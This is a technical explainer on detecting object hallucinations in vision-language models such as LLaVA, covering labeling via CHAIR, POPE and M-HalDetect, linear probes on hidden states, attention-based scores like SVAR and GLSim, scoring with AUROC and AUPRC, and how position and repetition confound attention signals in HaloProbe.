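# Detecting object hallucinations in vision-language models with probes, and how detector accuracy changes with model size

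## What an object hallucination is and how a detector is trained and scored

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes an image and some text and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about pictures and describe surroundings to people who cannot see them. Researchers often study open VLMs such as LLaVA, InstructBLIP and the Qwen-VL series; ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also accept images. VLMs sometimes name objects that are not in the picture, an error called object hallucination. Some detectors try to catch this error using the numbers that a model computes while it generates text. Most tests of these detectors have used small models, so whether detection gets easier or harder as models grow is a practical question.

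*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an early example. A captioning system called Neural Baby Talk described a photograph of a woman on the phone as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", although there is no bench in the photograph. The system is older than today's VLMs, but they make the same mistake, and the caption is short enough to follow from the model's input to a detector's score.

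The caption contains three object mentions (words that name an object): "woman", "cell phone" and "bench". The image shows a woman and a cell phone, so those mentions are faithful, but it shows no bench, so "bench" is hallucinated. Calling the black phone red would be an attribute error. Most work on object hallucination excludes attribute errors, as well as wrong counts and positions.

The error is common. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues found that between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions they tested named at least one absent object. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found that LLaVA named at least one absent object in 32.7% of its captions when asked for a short caption, and in 62.7% when asked for a brief description. The descriptions were about 40% longer.

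### How a VLM writes a caption

LLaVA has a simple design, similar to that of many other VLMs. An image encoder divides the picture into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A small network, the projector, converts these vectors to the size the language model uses. The resulting vectors, called image tokens, go in front of the text tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model then processes both in the same way.

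The model then writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and the tokens it has already written. It picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Many detector studies use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. When the model reaches "bench", its input includes the words "while sitting on a", which make "bench" a plausible next word whatever the photograph shows.

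The model computes the probabilities by passing its input through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a version with about seven billion parameters, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

The layers move information between tokens through attention heads. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 of these heads. For the current token, each head computes a weight for every token available to it, including image tokens. The weights sum to one, and the head combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. While the model writes "bench", one head may put most of its weight on patches of the photograph and another on the word "sitting". The model already computes hidden states and attention weights to produce the caption, so a detector that reads them adds little computation.

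### Where the labels come from

To train or test a detector, researchers need object mentions that are known to be correct or hallucinated. They mostly get these from CHAIR, POPE or M-HalDetect, which all usually use photographs from MS COCO. For that collection, people outlined objects of 80 kinds and wrote several reference captions per image.

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the matching procedure CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). A program splits the caption into words, makes plurals singular and looks each word up in a list of synonyms, so that "woman" becomes the COCO object "person". It handles compounds separately, so that "hot dog" doesn't count as "dog". It then compares the caption's objects with a list of objects known to be in the image. This second list combines the objects that annotators outlined with those mentioned in human reference captions,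 because each source has gaps. Annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, and people who write captions leave out much of what they see. When Rohrbach and colleagues used only one of the two sources, they counted more hallucinations, many of them wrongly.

In the example caption, "bench" matches nothing on the list, so CHAIR counts it as hallucinated. CHAIR-i, the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, is therefore 1/3. CHAIR-s, the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, is 1 because the only caption contains one. Detector research needs the verdict on each mention, which CHAIR reaches before computing these rates. *MetaToken* (2024), which presents an early trained detector, uses these verdicts as labels, which here would be 0 for "woman" and "cell phone" and 1 for "bench".

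The procedure is easy to run but has well-known faults. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists several. If a caption mentions an orange jacket, "orange" can be counted as a hallucinated fruit. This happened so often with two of their models that Chen and colleagues dropped the word, though they reached the same conclusions with it left in, so this fault had little effect on their comparison. If a caption calls an empty park a great place for people to spend an afternoon, "people" counts as a hallucination. So does "cat" when a caption quotes the word from a shirt. The matching also misses errors in number, so a caption that describes two people in a picture of one passes. Finding the right token takes care too, because a naive search for "table" stops at "tablecloth". *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal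 LLMs* (2024) is harsher and describes both CHAIR and a variant that adds a GPT model to the matching as significantly noisy.

The human annotations also contain errors. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports a review of 600 COCO images in which the original annotators had missed 13.1% of the objects. This figure overstates the problem for CHAIR, because missing one person in a crowd makes no difference if another person was outlined. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) is a better guide. Two people rechecked which kinds of object appear in 500 COCO images and found that 1.7% of the objects marked absent were present, such as people behind glass or chairs behind a tennis player. They also found that 9.3% of the objects marked present were absent, including a scooter mislabeled as a motorcycle and parsley mislabeled as broccoli. A further 13.8% of the "present" labels were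 too ambiguous to settle.

The 1.7% is a share of all the objects labeled absent that the benchmark asked about. A detector study labels only the objects the model mentioned, and a model is more likely to mention a chair that is half hidden than one that is absent. The share of wrong labels could therefore be much higher among mentions labeled "hallucinated". Findings differ on how much such noise affects comparisons. *CONCOR* (2026) reports that deleting 10% or 20% of the annotations on 200 images did not change its ranking of hallucination-reducing methods, whereas Neuhaus and Hein found that correcting the labels markedly changed the ranking of models.

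The labels that Neuhaus and Hein corrected belong to POPE, which Li and colleagues designed to avoid parsing captions. The model answers yes/no questions such as "Is there a bench in the image?" Each of 500 images gets three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, with the absent objects chosen in one of three ways. The random version picks them at random. The popular version uses the most frequent COCO objects missing from the image. The adversarial version uses the missing objects that most often appear together with the objects in view, which might mean asking about skis in a snowboarding scene, an example from *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026). Each version has 3,000 questions, half with the answer "yes". Early VLMs did badly, and LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% of the questions in the random version.

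On POPE, the detector scores the answer token instead of an object mention. This gives clean labels but makes the task rather different, because the question already names the object and the model answers in a single step. A wrong "no" is an omission rather than an object hallucination, but a detector of wrong answers must catch it too.

M-HalDetect replaces the matching rules with human judgement. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had InstructBLIP write four detailed descriptions of each of 4,000 COCO images. Ten annotators, who first had to reach 85% accuracy in a training course, marked stretches of these texts as accurate, inaccurate, analysis (interpretation that the image can neither prove nor refute) or unsure. Unmarked words count as accurate. The labels cover wrong attributes and relations as well as absent objects,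 and human annotators can tell that "orange" in "an orange jacket" is a colour and not a fruit.

Labeling whole phrases is less precise about where the error is. In the example caption, an annotator might mark "while sitting on a bench" as inaccurate, although only "bench" names an absent object. *HalLoc* (2025) makes this criticism and offers 155,000 samples with labels for single tokens instead.

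### Training the simplest probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal signals as input and leaves the model unchanged. The simplest kind uses one hidden state per object mention. To train one, a researcher has the VLM caption a few thousand images and stores the hidden state at each mention. If an object's name spans several tokens, the researcher must choose which to use. Chen and colleagues take the first token ("cell" in "cell phone") and use only the first mention of each object in a caption. CHAIR supplies the label for each stored hidden state.

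The probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w a vector of weights of the same length, b a single number, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the mention is hallucinated. If w·h + b comes to 0.4 for "bench", then p is about 0.60.

Ordinary logistic regression fits w and b by finding the values that make the known labels most probable. This means minimising the sum of −log p over the hallucinated mentions and −log(1 − p) over the faithful ones. Training usually adds a penalty on large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights and limited data can fit chance patterns in the training set. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the probe has 4,096 weights plus b, which makes 4,097 numbers to fit. Geometrically, fitting the probe is a search for one direction in the space of hidden states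 along which hallucinated and faithful mentions separate.

A detector has to be tested on different images from those it was trained on. Mentions from one caption share a scene and much of their context, so splitting the mentions at random would put near-copies in both the training and test sets and inflate the score. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, train on the mentions from 80% of the images and test on those from the other 20%. A linear probe on the last hidden state, which they include as a baseline for their own detector, reaches an AUROC of 0.884 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) on LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with CHAIR-style labels. It reaches 0.952 on POPE but only 0.763 on M-HalDetect.

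InstructBLIP wrote the M-HalDetect descriptions, so getting LLaVA's hidden states for them requires teacher forcing, which means feeding LLaVA the finished text token by token and recording its hidden states. The generating model, whose text is being checked, is therefore different from the reading model, whose hidden states the detector uses. The weak result on M-HalDetect is more likely due to the dataset's broader range of errors and looser labels than to this mismatch, because the same probe on InstructBLIP itself did no better there (0.748), although it reached 0.901 on InstructBLIP's COCO captions.

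A good score is little evidence of what information the probe uses. Logistic regression uses any information that improves its predictions, and the hidden state at "bench" contains information about the image, the preceding words and the word's position in the caption. Position alone predicts hallucination fairly well.

### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each mention a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which the detector flags the mention as a hallucination. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

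AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated mention has a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Five mentions with invented scores are enough to calculate it by hand. Three come from the bench caption and two from another caption in Rohrbach and colleagues' paper, "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", whose image contains no fork.

| Mention | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
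| cell phone | faithful | 0.80 |
| fork | hallucinated | 0.70 |
| bench | hallucinated | 0.60 |
| broccoli | faithful | 0.30 |
| woman | faithful | 0.10 |

Two hallucinated and three faithful mentions make six pairs. Both hallucinated mentions, "fork" and "bench", score above "broccoli" and "woman" but below "cell phone". Four of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.67.

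AUPRC is based on precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of hallucinated mentions that trigger an alarm. A common way to compute it is to go down the list from the top and average the precision at the hallucinated mentions. At "fork", one of the two alarms so far is correct, so precision is 1/2. At "bench", it is 2/3. The average is 0.58, while random guessing would give about 0.40 because two of the five mentions are hallucinated.

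Now suppose the model had written ten times as many faithful mentions, so that each faithful row appears ten times with the same score. AUROC stays at 0.67, because 40 of 60 pairs are in the right order. But ten "cell phone" rows now rank above "fork", so precision falls to 1/11 at "fork" and 2/12 at "bench". AUPRC drops from 0.58 to 0.13, even though the detector hasn't changed. Guessing would now give an AUPRC of about 0.06.

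AUPRC depends on the share of mentions that are hallucinated. When Chen and colleagues scored mentions by how improbable the model had found them, AUROC was almost the same for Qwen3VL-8B (0.665) and Gemma-4-E4B (0.654), but AUPRC was 0.357 for Qwen and 0.270 for Gemma. Much of that gap must come from the share of hallucinated mentions, which was 20.8% for Qwen and 15.1% for Gemma. The share can also change within a single model. In tests by Li and colleagues, rewording the prompt raised LLaVA's share of hallucinated objects from 10.5% to 18.8%. AUPRC is therefore hard to interpret without the share of hallucinated mentions, and comparing it across model sizes is risky if the larger model hallucinates less. AUROC avoids this problem, but it can be high even when most of a detector's alarms are false.

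### Detectors that need only output probabilities

A probe on hidden states needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have when a company offers its VLM only as a service. Some detectors use only the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Chen and colleagues call these black-box methods and test two of them. They call methods that read hidden states or attention white-box methods.

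The negative log likelihood (NLL) of a token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote. Suppose that after "sitting on a" the model gives "bench" a probability of 0.4, "couch" 0.3 and "chair" 0.3. The NLL of "bench" is 0.92, using natural logarithms. If the model gives "cell" 0.9 and "phone" 0.1 after "talking on a", the NLL of "cell" is 0.11, and the score ranks the two mentions correctly.

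Entropy, the sum of −p log p over all candidates, measures how widely the model spreads its probability. It is 1.09 before "bench" and 0.33 before "cell". The small uncertainty before "cell" is only about wording, since "cell phone" and "phone" name the same thing. Neither score distinguishes uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about the image, and neither helps when the model is confidently wrong.

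Over six VLMs, Chen and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.703 for NLL and 0.719 for entropy, which is clearly better than guessing but below the best white-box methods, at about 0.81. Wang and colleagues found such scores almost useless on COCO captions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, their probability baseline has an AUROC of 0.486 and their entropy baseline 0.482, while Chen and colleagues report 0.724 and 0.734 for the same model with the same type of label. The gap is too large for chance. One possible explanation, which is a guess, is that Wang and colleagues' baselines, called AvgProb and AvgEnt, average over many tokens of the response instead of the object's own. All mentions in a caption would then get similar scores, and most of the signal would be lost. A detector's margin over "output probabilities" therefore depends heavily on which version of them a study used.

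On POPE, the probability baseline of Wang and colleagues does far better, scoring 0.933 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, close to the hidden-state probe's 0.952. This is probably due in large part to teacher forcing, which they used for some answers to make the model process a "yes" or "no" it might not have chosen. A low probability for a forced answer shows that the model would have answered otherwise, and because its own answer on POPE is usually right, the forced answer is usually wrong.

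## Untrained scores from attention and image features

Output probabilities cannot separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about what the image shows, so several detectors instead measure how the model used the image. Each computes an untrained score by applying a fixed formula to attention weights or hidden states, without fitting a classifier to labels.

Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen counter with plates, a knife and a spoon but no fork, and a VLM's caption ends with "a knife and a fork". A useful score has to separate "fork" from "knife", although both words suit the scene.

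### Summed visual attention ratio

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, proposed the summed visual attention ratio (SVAR), which measures how much attention goes to the image while the model writes an object's name. The visual attention ratio (VAR) is the share of head h's weight, in layer l, that lands on the image at that step:

VAR(l, h) = Σᵢ A(l, h, i),

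where A(l, h, i) is the weight on image token i. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 576 image tokens. SVAR averages this ratio over the H heads of a layer and adds up the averages for layers 5 to 18:

SVAR = Σ (l = 5 to 18) (1/H) Σ (h = 1 to H) VAR(l, h).

The sum covers 14 layers, so SVAR lies between 0 and 14. If the heads put an average of 20% of their attention on the image at "knife" and 12% at "fork", the scores are 2.8 and 1.68. The lower score marks "fork" as more likely to be a hallucination.

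Jiang and colleagues chose the layers by studying LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for 2,000 COCO images. Attention to the image was high from layer 5 to layer 26, and they divided this range in two with a technique called the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 for text-only models. A language model normally multiplies its last hidden state by an output matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to hidden states from earlier layers, and here to those of image tokens:

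p(word | i, l) = softmax(W·h(i, l))[word],

where h(i, l) is the hidden state of image token i at layer l and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In layers 19 to 26, the most probable words matched what the patches showed. In layers 5 to 18 they mostly did not, even though object mentions drew heavily on the image there. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the model first gathers visual information into the object token and then interprets it. If it gathers too little in layers 5 to 18, the later layers have less to go on and a hallucination becomes more likely.

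On the 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated mentions in these captions, SVAR reached an AUROC of 0.74 and an average precision of 0.88. The average precision is high partly because Jiang and colleagues counted real mentions as the positive class. Since 70% of the mentions were real, random guessing would score about 0.70.

A small neural network trained on the individual ratios instead of their average performed much better. Using the 448 ratios per mention from layers 5 to 18, one for each head, raised the AUROC to 0.902. Averaging over heads therefore discards much of the useful information. These results only weakly support the choice of layers, because a network trained on layers 0 to 4 reached 0.896.

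An intervention by Jiang and colleagues provides better support. When they increased attention to the image in layers 5 to 18, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 53.0% to 25.0%, while an F1 score for the objects named barely changed (76.7 to 76.1). Increasing it in layers 19 to 26 left the share almost unchanged, at 53.4%. The intervention added the most attention to patches that many heads already attended to, so the improvement may be partly due to where the attention was added as well as how much.

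SVAR should detect the hallucinated fork if the model produced the word mainly from word associations learned in training, with little attention to the photograph. It would probably miss the error if the model misidentified the spoon as a fork, because attention to the image could then be as high as for a real object.

### Matching the object to image patches

Internal confidence, which Nick Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, checks whether the image tokens themselves decode to the object's name. Park and Li (2025), in *GLSim*, give its formula for an object o as

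IC(o) = max over all i and l of p(o | i, l).

The intuition is that if the picture contains a fork, at least one patch should decode to "fork" in at least one layer. The weakness is that the score takes the maximum over 576 patches and 32 layers, so one false match among 18,432 chances is enough for a hallucinated object to pass. A patch showing the spoon in the kitchen could easily decode to "fork", and the hallucinated fork would then be accepted as real. Park and Li show examples in which hallucinated objects get high confidence from unrelated patches.

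In a model like LLaVA, image tokens cannot attend to the caption that follows them, so the internal confidence score for "fork" is the same wherever the word appears in the caption. This protects the score from some of the caption's influence, but the score also ignores everything the model computed while writing the word.

Contextual lens brings in the hidden state of the mention. Phukan and colleagues designed it in 2025 for whole sentences, and Park and Li adapted it to single objects:

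CL(o) = max over i of cos(h(o), h(i)).

Here h(o) is the hidden state at the object's name, h(i) is the hidden state of an image token, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The two hidden states can come from different layers. The intuition is that the hidden state at a real object's name should resemble that of some patch showing the object. For "fork", the best match might be a patch of the spoon or of a plate, and if the match is close enough, the error goes undetected.

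Park and Li's own score, GLSim, combines two similarities:

local(o) = average of cos(h(o), h(i)) over the K patches with the highest p(o | i, l),

global(o) = cos(h(o), h(last token of the prompt)),

GLSim(o) = w·global(o) + (1 − w)·local(o).

The last token of the prompt comes after the image and the instruction, so its hidden state can summarise both. A real object should suit the whole scene and resemble particular patches of the image. Park and Li use a global part to check the first and a local part to check the second, and they show why both are needed with two hallucinations. The global part missed a "dining table" at a birthday party because a table suited the scene, but the local part detected the error because no patch resembled a table closely enough. In a picture of a motorcycle, the local part missed a "handbag" because the leather seat resembled one, but the global part detected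 the error because a handbag did not suit the scene.

A fork suits a kitchen, so the global part would help little. The local part would probably catch a hallucinated fork if the counter were empty, but both parts could fail if a spoon were in view.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, GLSim reached an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.793 for its global part alone and 0.788 for its local part alone. Park and Li chose the layers, the number of patches (K = 32) and the weight (w = 0.6) on a separate validation set, so the method needs some labeled data even though it doesn't train a classifier.

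GLSim was also tested at a single threshold, which gives a better idea of how it would work in use. It classified 81.8% of mentions correctly, and 71.8% of the mentions it flagged were hallucinations. About 78% of the objects LLaVA mentioned in the COCO sample were really in the image, so a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 78% of the time. If the share was the same in this test, the published figures imply that GLSim caught a little under 30% of the hallucinations. Asking LLaVA a yes/no question about each object did slightly worse, with 79.5% correct, and took 8.1 seconds per image, compared with 1.6 for GLSim.

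### Attention to the text already written

If little attention goes to the image, it has to go somewhere else. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, measured how much goes to the part of the caption that the model has already written, which they call the prelim. Their prelim attention score (PAS) is

PAS(o) = (1/H) Σ (h = 1 to H) Σⱼ A(l, h, j),

where j runs over the caption tokens before the object and l is by default the first layer, layer 0. A high score suggests that the model inferred the object from its own words. In the kitchen caption, "fork" comes right after "a knife and a", and heavy attention to those words would raise the score and trigger an alarm.

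Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested the idea behind the score more directly by swapping the image. They kept the caption up to the object, replaced the image with others (one for each kind of object in the dataset, so 80 for COCO), and compared the model's scores for the object's name with the original image and with the replacements. If "fork" is almost as likely after "a knife and a" whatever the image shows, the image contributed little. This comparison detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.766 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.881 on another VLM, MiniGPT-4, which is good evidence that hallucinated mentions depend less on the image. However, the method takes a lot of compute because each check needs dozens of extra runs of the model.

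PAS takes almost no compute and did better on LLaVA, at 0.842, but its explanation is less well supported. In layer 0, Hoang-Xuan and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy from attention to any part of the input: the image (0.841), the instruction (0.839) or the marker that opens the text (0.831). The caption's tokens do not yet contain any information from the image in that layer, so it is hard to see how the attention weights could reflect the model relying on text instead of the image.

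A simpler explanation is that a longer caption has more tokens to attend to, so its share of attention tends to rise and the other shares tend to fall, whether or not the next object is real. Since later mentions are more often hallucinated, PAS could do well partly because it tracks how far into the caption a mention comes. It might then wrongly flag a real fork mentioned at the end of a long caption.

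*AdaIAT* (2026) adds to the doubt because it treats hallucination by increasing attention to the generated text, the opposite of what PAS would suggest. It measures the average attention per caption token and finds that real and hallucinated objects typically differ by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. Both results can be true, since total attention over many tokens can rise while the average per token falls.

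### Two comparisons that disagree

Park and Li and Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested many of the same scores on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Both used 5,000 random COCO images, greedy decoding and labels from CHAIR-style matching, and their prompts differed by only a few words. These are the AUROCs they report:

| Score | Park and Li | Hoang-Xuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log likelihood | 0.637 | 0.565 |
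| Entropy | 0.640 | 0.717 |
| Internal confidence | 0.729 | 0.751 |
| SVAR | 0.747 | 0.815 |
| Contextual lens | 0.754 | not tested |
| GLSim | 0.837 | 0.641 |
| PAS | not tested | 0.842 |

GLSim is the best score in one comparison and among the worst in the other. The drop of almost 0.2 is far too large to be explained by a different random sample of images, and Hoang-Xuan and colleagues state that they used published settings where these existed, so a difference in implementation seems the most likely cause. Each paper also ranks its own score first for this model, which is a reason to wait for a comparison by people who designed none of the scores.

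SVAR and internal confidence perform better, and SVAR is ahead in both columns. But all the scores that Park and Li tested did worse on the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B than on LLaVA-1.5-7B. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GLSim fell to 0.761, SVAR to 0.708 and internal confidence to 0.603.

### Evidence against attention as a sign of truth

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption behind SVAR in *Same Attention, Different Truths*. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images and measured attention to the image in layers 20 to 27, where it was strongest for object mentions. They found no systematic difference in this attention between real and hallucinated objects.

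Correct and hallucinated objects differed in what the attended patches contained. When the model wrote "suitcase" correctly, the logit lens decoded those patches to pieces of words such as "suit" and "lug" (as in "luggage"). When it hallucinated a cell phone, the patches showed a blurry spot on the ground and did not decode to anything like a phone.

Wang, Yang and colleagues then masked the most attended patches and had the model write the description again. In about two thirds of cases the hallucinated object disappeared, which suggests that the model had misread something in the picture. In the other third, the object stayed in the description and attention moved elsewhere. For example, the model described a microwave in a kitchen without one, and the room alone seems to have been enough to prompt the word. A hallucinated fork could come from a misread spoon or from the habit of writing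 "a knife and a fork". Either way, strong attention to some part of the image does not show that a fork is there.

They turned this into a detector that takes the three most attended patches, decodes them and compares the resulting words with the object's name. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.793, against 0.684 for SVAR and 0.681 for internal confidence. Even in this test, SVAR came second among four methods. For the fork, the new detector's result would depend on whether "spoon" counts as close enough to "fork" on its measure of word similarity.

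In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) used a set of tests called the VLM Reliability Probe to examine a different assumption, that an answer is more trustworthy when attention is concentrated on one part of the image. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each answer, they averaged attention over heads and answer tokens to get a map over the image patches, and rescaled the map to sum to one. They then computed the map's entropy, which is high when attention is spread out, and counted the separate clusters of strongly attended patches.

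Over 3,090 questions, answer correctness had almost no correlation with the attention map's entropy (−0.012) or its number of clusters (0.001). The models still relied on the patches they attended to, since masking the top 30% cut accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma.

Probes on hidden states did far better than entropy and cluster counts, but the comparison is uneven because the probes were trained on labels. On POPE, the yes/no benchmark, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.956 for LLaVA and 0.971 for Qwen2-VL, though only 0.738 for PaliGemma. A fairer comparison is with a classifier that Mann and colleagues trained on attention features from all 32 layers. It reached 0.725, which is 0.23 below the hidden-state probe on LLaVA.

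The POPE results may rest on few errors. The study kept 20% of its 1,000 POPE questions for testing, and Qwen2-VL answered 87.4% of POPE correctly, so the test set may have contained only about 25 wrong answers from that model. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with largely the same authors, repeats the POPE figures and adds results on other benchmarks. It lists the same three AUROCs for POPE and for LLaVA-Bench, a set of 90 open-ended questions. Identical results on such different tests are implausible, so the LLaVA-Bench column is best ignored. On VQA v2, a benchmark of general questions about images, the paper reports that the hidden-state probe beat the model's output confidence for LLaVA (0.745 against 0.559) but lost to it for PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL.

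### The reply open to defenders of attention scores

Neither line of work tests what SVAR measures. Wang, Yang and colleagues found equal attention in layers 20 to 27, whereas SVAR adds up attention in layers 5 to 18. The VLM Reliability Probe rescales each attention map to sum to one, which removes the total attention, the only quantity SVAR uses. Two models that put 10% and 60% of their attention on the image would get the same entropy if they spread it the same way. In addition, about two thirds of the 3,090 questions were about counting or spatial relations, so the near-zero correlations only partly concern absent objects.

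Defenders can add that heads may still differ when their averages are equal. Jiang and colleagues trained a small network on the ratios of single heads, and it reached 0.873 for layers 19 to 26, almost the same range in which Wang, Yang and colleagues saw no difference on average. Attention can therefore help detection even where its average amount does not, but this is a reason to use trained probes rather than fixed formulas such as SVAR.

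The reply does not account for an object's position in the caption. If attention to the image declines as a caption gets longer, and later mentions are more often hallucinated, SVAR would separate real from hallucinated objects even if attention had no bearing on whether an object is there. The paper on HaloProbe, a trained detector, reports that the attention gap between real and hallucinated objects reverses among mentions at the same position.

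## HaloProbe, a token-level probe that corrects for caption patterns

If attention to the image mostly depends on how far along a caption is, a detector that uses attention may learn caption patterns and little about the picture. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *HaloProbe* and built a trained detector of the same name to address it. The detector learns separately from the model's internal signals and from caption patterns, then combines the two results. Earlier detectors combined both kinds of information in a single classifier.

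### Earlier classifiers for single object mentions

The detector in *MetaToken* describes each object mention with 42 numbers. Two are the mention's relative position in the caption and the number of times the caption names the object. Eight come from the output probabilities, including the entropy, the log probability of the object's name, and the sum of the log probabilities of all tokens from the start of the caption to the object. The other 32 are the average attention to the image tokens, one for each attention head. A logistic regression or a gradient boosting model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, uses these numbers to predict whether the object is hallucinated.

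The gradient boosting version was trained on captions for 4,000 COCO images and tested on captions for another 1,000. Its AUROC was between 0.889 and 0.910 for four VLMs, compared with 0.67 to 0.73 for a classifier that used only the log probability. It still raised many false alarms. About 10% of InstructBLIP's object mentions were hallucinated, and at the threshold that caught 80% of these hallucinations, only 37% of the alarms were correct.

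*MetaToken* also ranks the features by how early LASSO, a regression method that drops weak features, selects them. The number of times the caption names the object came first on average, followed by attention and the cumulated log probability. Relative position came last, but position may still matter. The cumulated log probability gets more negative with every token, so it already tracks position and probably leaves little for the position feature to add.

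Hidden states are the main alternative to such hand-picked features. *Reference-free Hallucination Detection for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared three kinds of detector on four VLMs, and classifiers trained on labels beat detectors based on uncertainty or on consistency between answers. Among trained detectors, neither hidden states nor hand-picked features are clearly better. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the linear probe on the last hidden state had an average AUROC of 0.906 on COCO captions over six VLMs, compared with 0.898 for MetaToken. On M-HalDetect, MetaToken was ahead, with 0.804 against 0.749.

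A hidden-state probe can use different tokens and layers. The detector in *TruthPrInt* (2025) uses the token before the object, because the model predicts the object's name from that token's hidden state. For "fork" in "a knife and a fork", that token is the second "a". The probe can therefore flag a possible hallucination before the model writes "fork", and it has to learn general signs of hallucination instead of recognising particular words. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) found that linear probes on four VLMs worked best at layers about 40% to 60% of the way through the model. Wang and colleagues' baseline uses the last hidden state, so it may understate what a hidden-state probe can do.

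However, a hidden-state probe can detect hallucinations fairly well without any visual evidence. Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, ran LLaVA-1.5-7B over its own captions twice, once with the image and once without. They trained a separate small neural network on each run's last-layer hidden states. The F1 score for tokens labeled inaccurate was 0.661 with the image and 0.638 without it. They think the network trained without the image probably learned that later tokens are more often wrong. The words themselves could also have helped, since models hallucinate some objects more often than others.

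The image did affect the hidden states in a useful way, since F1 rose to 0.717 when Sun and colleagues subtracted the state without the image from the state with it. These scores are not comparable with those for single object mentions, because the labels were coarse and most of a sentence could be labeled inaccurate because of one absent object.

### Why average attention can mislead

SVAR relies on the model attending more to the image when it mentions a real object than when it mentions a hallucinated one. Zohrabi and colleagues found that this difference depends on how one groups the mentions. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses when the data is split into groups. The invented numbers below show how this can happen.

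| Position (invented data) | Faithful mentions | Average attention to image | Hallucinated mentions | Average attention to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80 | 20% | 4 | 22% |
| Late | 20 | 10% | 16 | 12% |
| All | 100 | 18% | 20 | 14% |

At both positions, hallucinated mentions get two percentage points more attention than faithful ones. Over the whole caption they get four points less, because most of them come late, when every mention gets less attention. The low attention in the bottom row is therefore a sign of late mentions, but without the other rows it would look like a sign of hallucination.

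The real data have the same pattern. Zohrabi and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 5,000 COCO images and averaged the attention to the 20 most attended image patches over all heads in layers 5 to 18, the layers that SVAR uses. Attention fell as captions went on, and hallucinated objects tended to come later than faithful ones. Faithful mentions had more attention when all positions were pooled, although hallucinated mentions had more at most individual positions.

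Repetition is a second confounder, a factor related to both attention and hallucination. The model attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than in later mentions, even if the object isn't there. LLaVA usually mentions a hallucinated object only once but often repeats a real one. At a given position in the caption, mentions of real objects therefore include more repeats, which lowers their average attention to the image.

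Suppose that in the invented data, first mentions get 22% early and 12% late, whether or not the object is real, while repeats get 14% early and 8% late. If 20 of the 80 early faithful mentions and 10 of the 20 late faithful mentions are repeats, and no hallucinated mentions are, the averages match the table. The gap at each position then comes entirely from repetition. In LLaVA's captions, too, the gap largely disappeared when Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position.

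Of the two confounders, position makes faithful mentions appear to draw more attention, while repetition makes them appear to draw less. When both are held fixed, average attention in these layers is a poor indicator of whether an object is in the picture. This is strong evidence against the usual explanation of SVAR, but it doesn't test the score directly, because SVAR counts attention to all 576 image tokens, not just the top 20.

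The result also varies by layer. Among first mentions, attention hardly differed between real and hallucinated objects in the first ten layers, but in the last ten, hallucinated objects sometimes had more attention than real ones.

### How HaloProbe combines the evidence

Position and repetition help predict hallucination, but including them in a detector is risky because they are easy to learn. A network may rely on them and make little use of thousands of attention values that are harder to learn from. Class imbalance makes this worse. In these captions, a classifier that labels every mention faithful is right more than 84% of the time, so a network can achieve a low training error while learning little about hallucinations.

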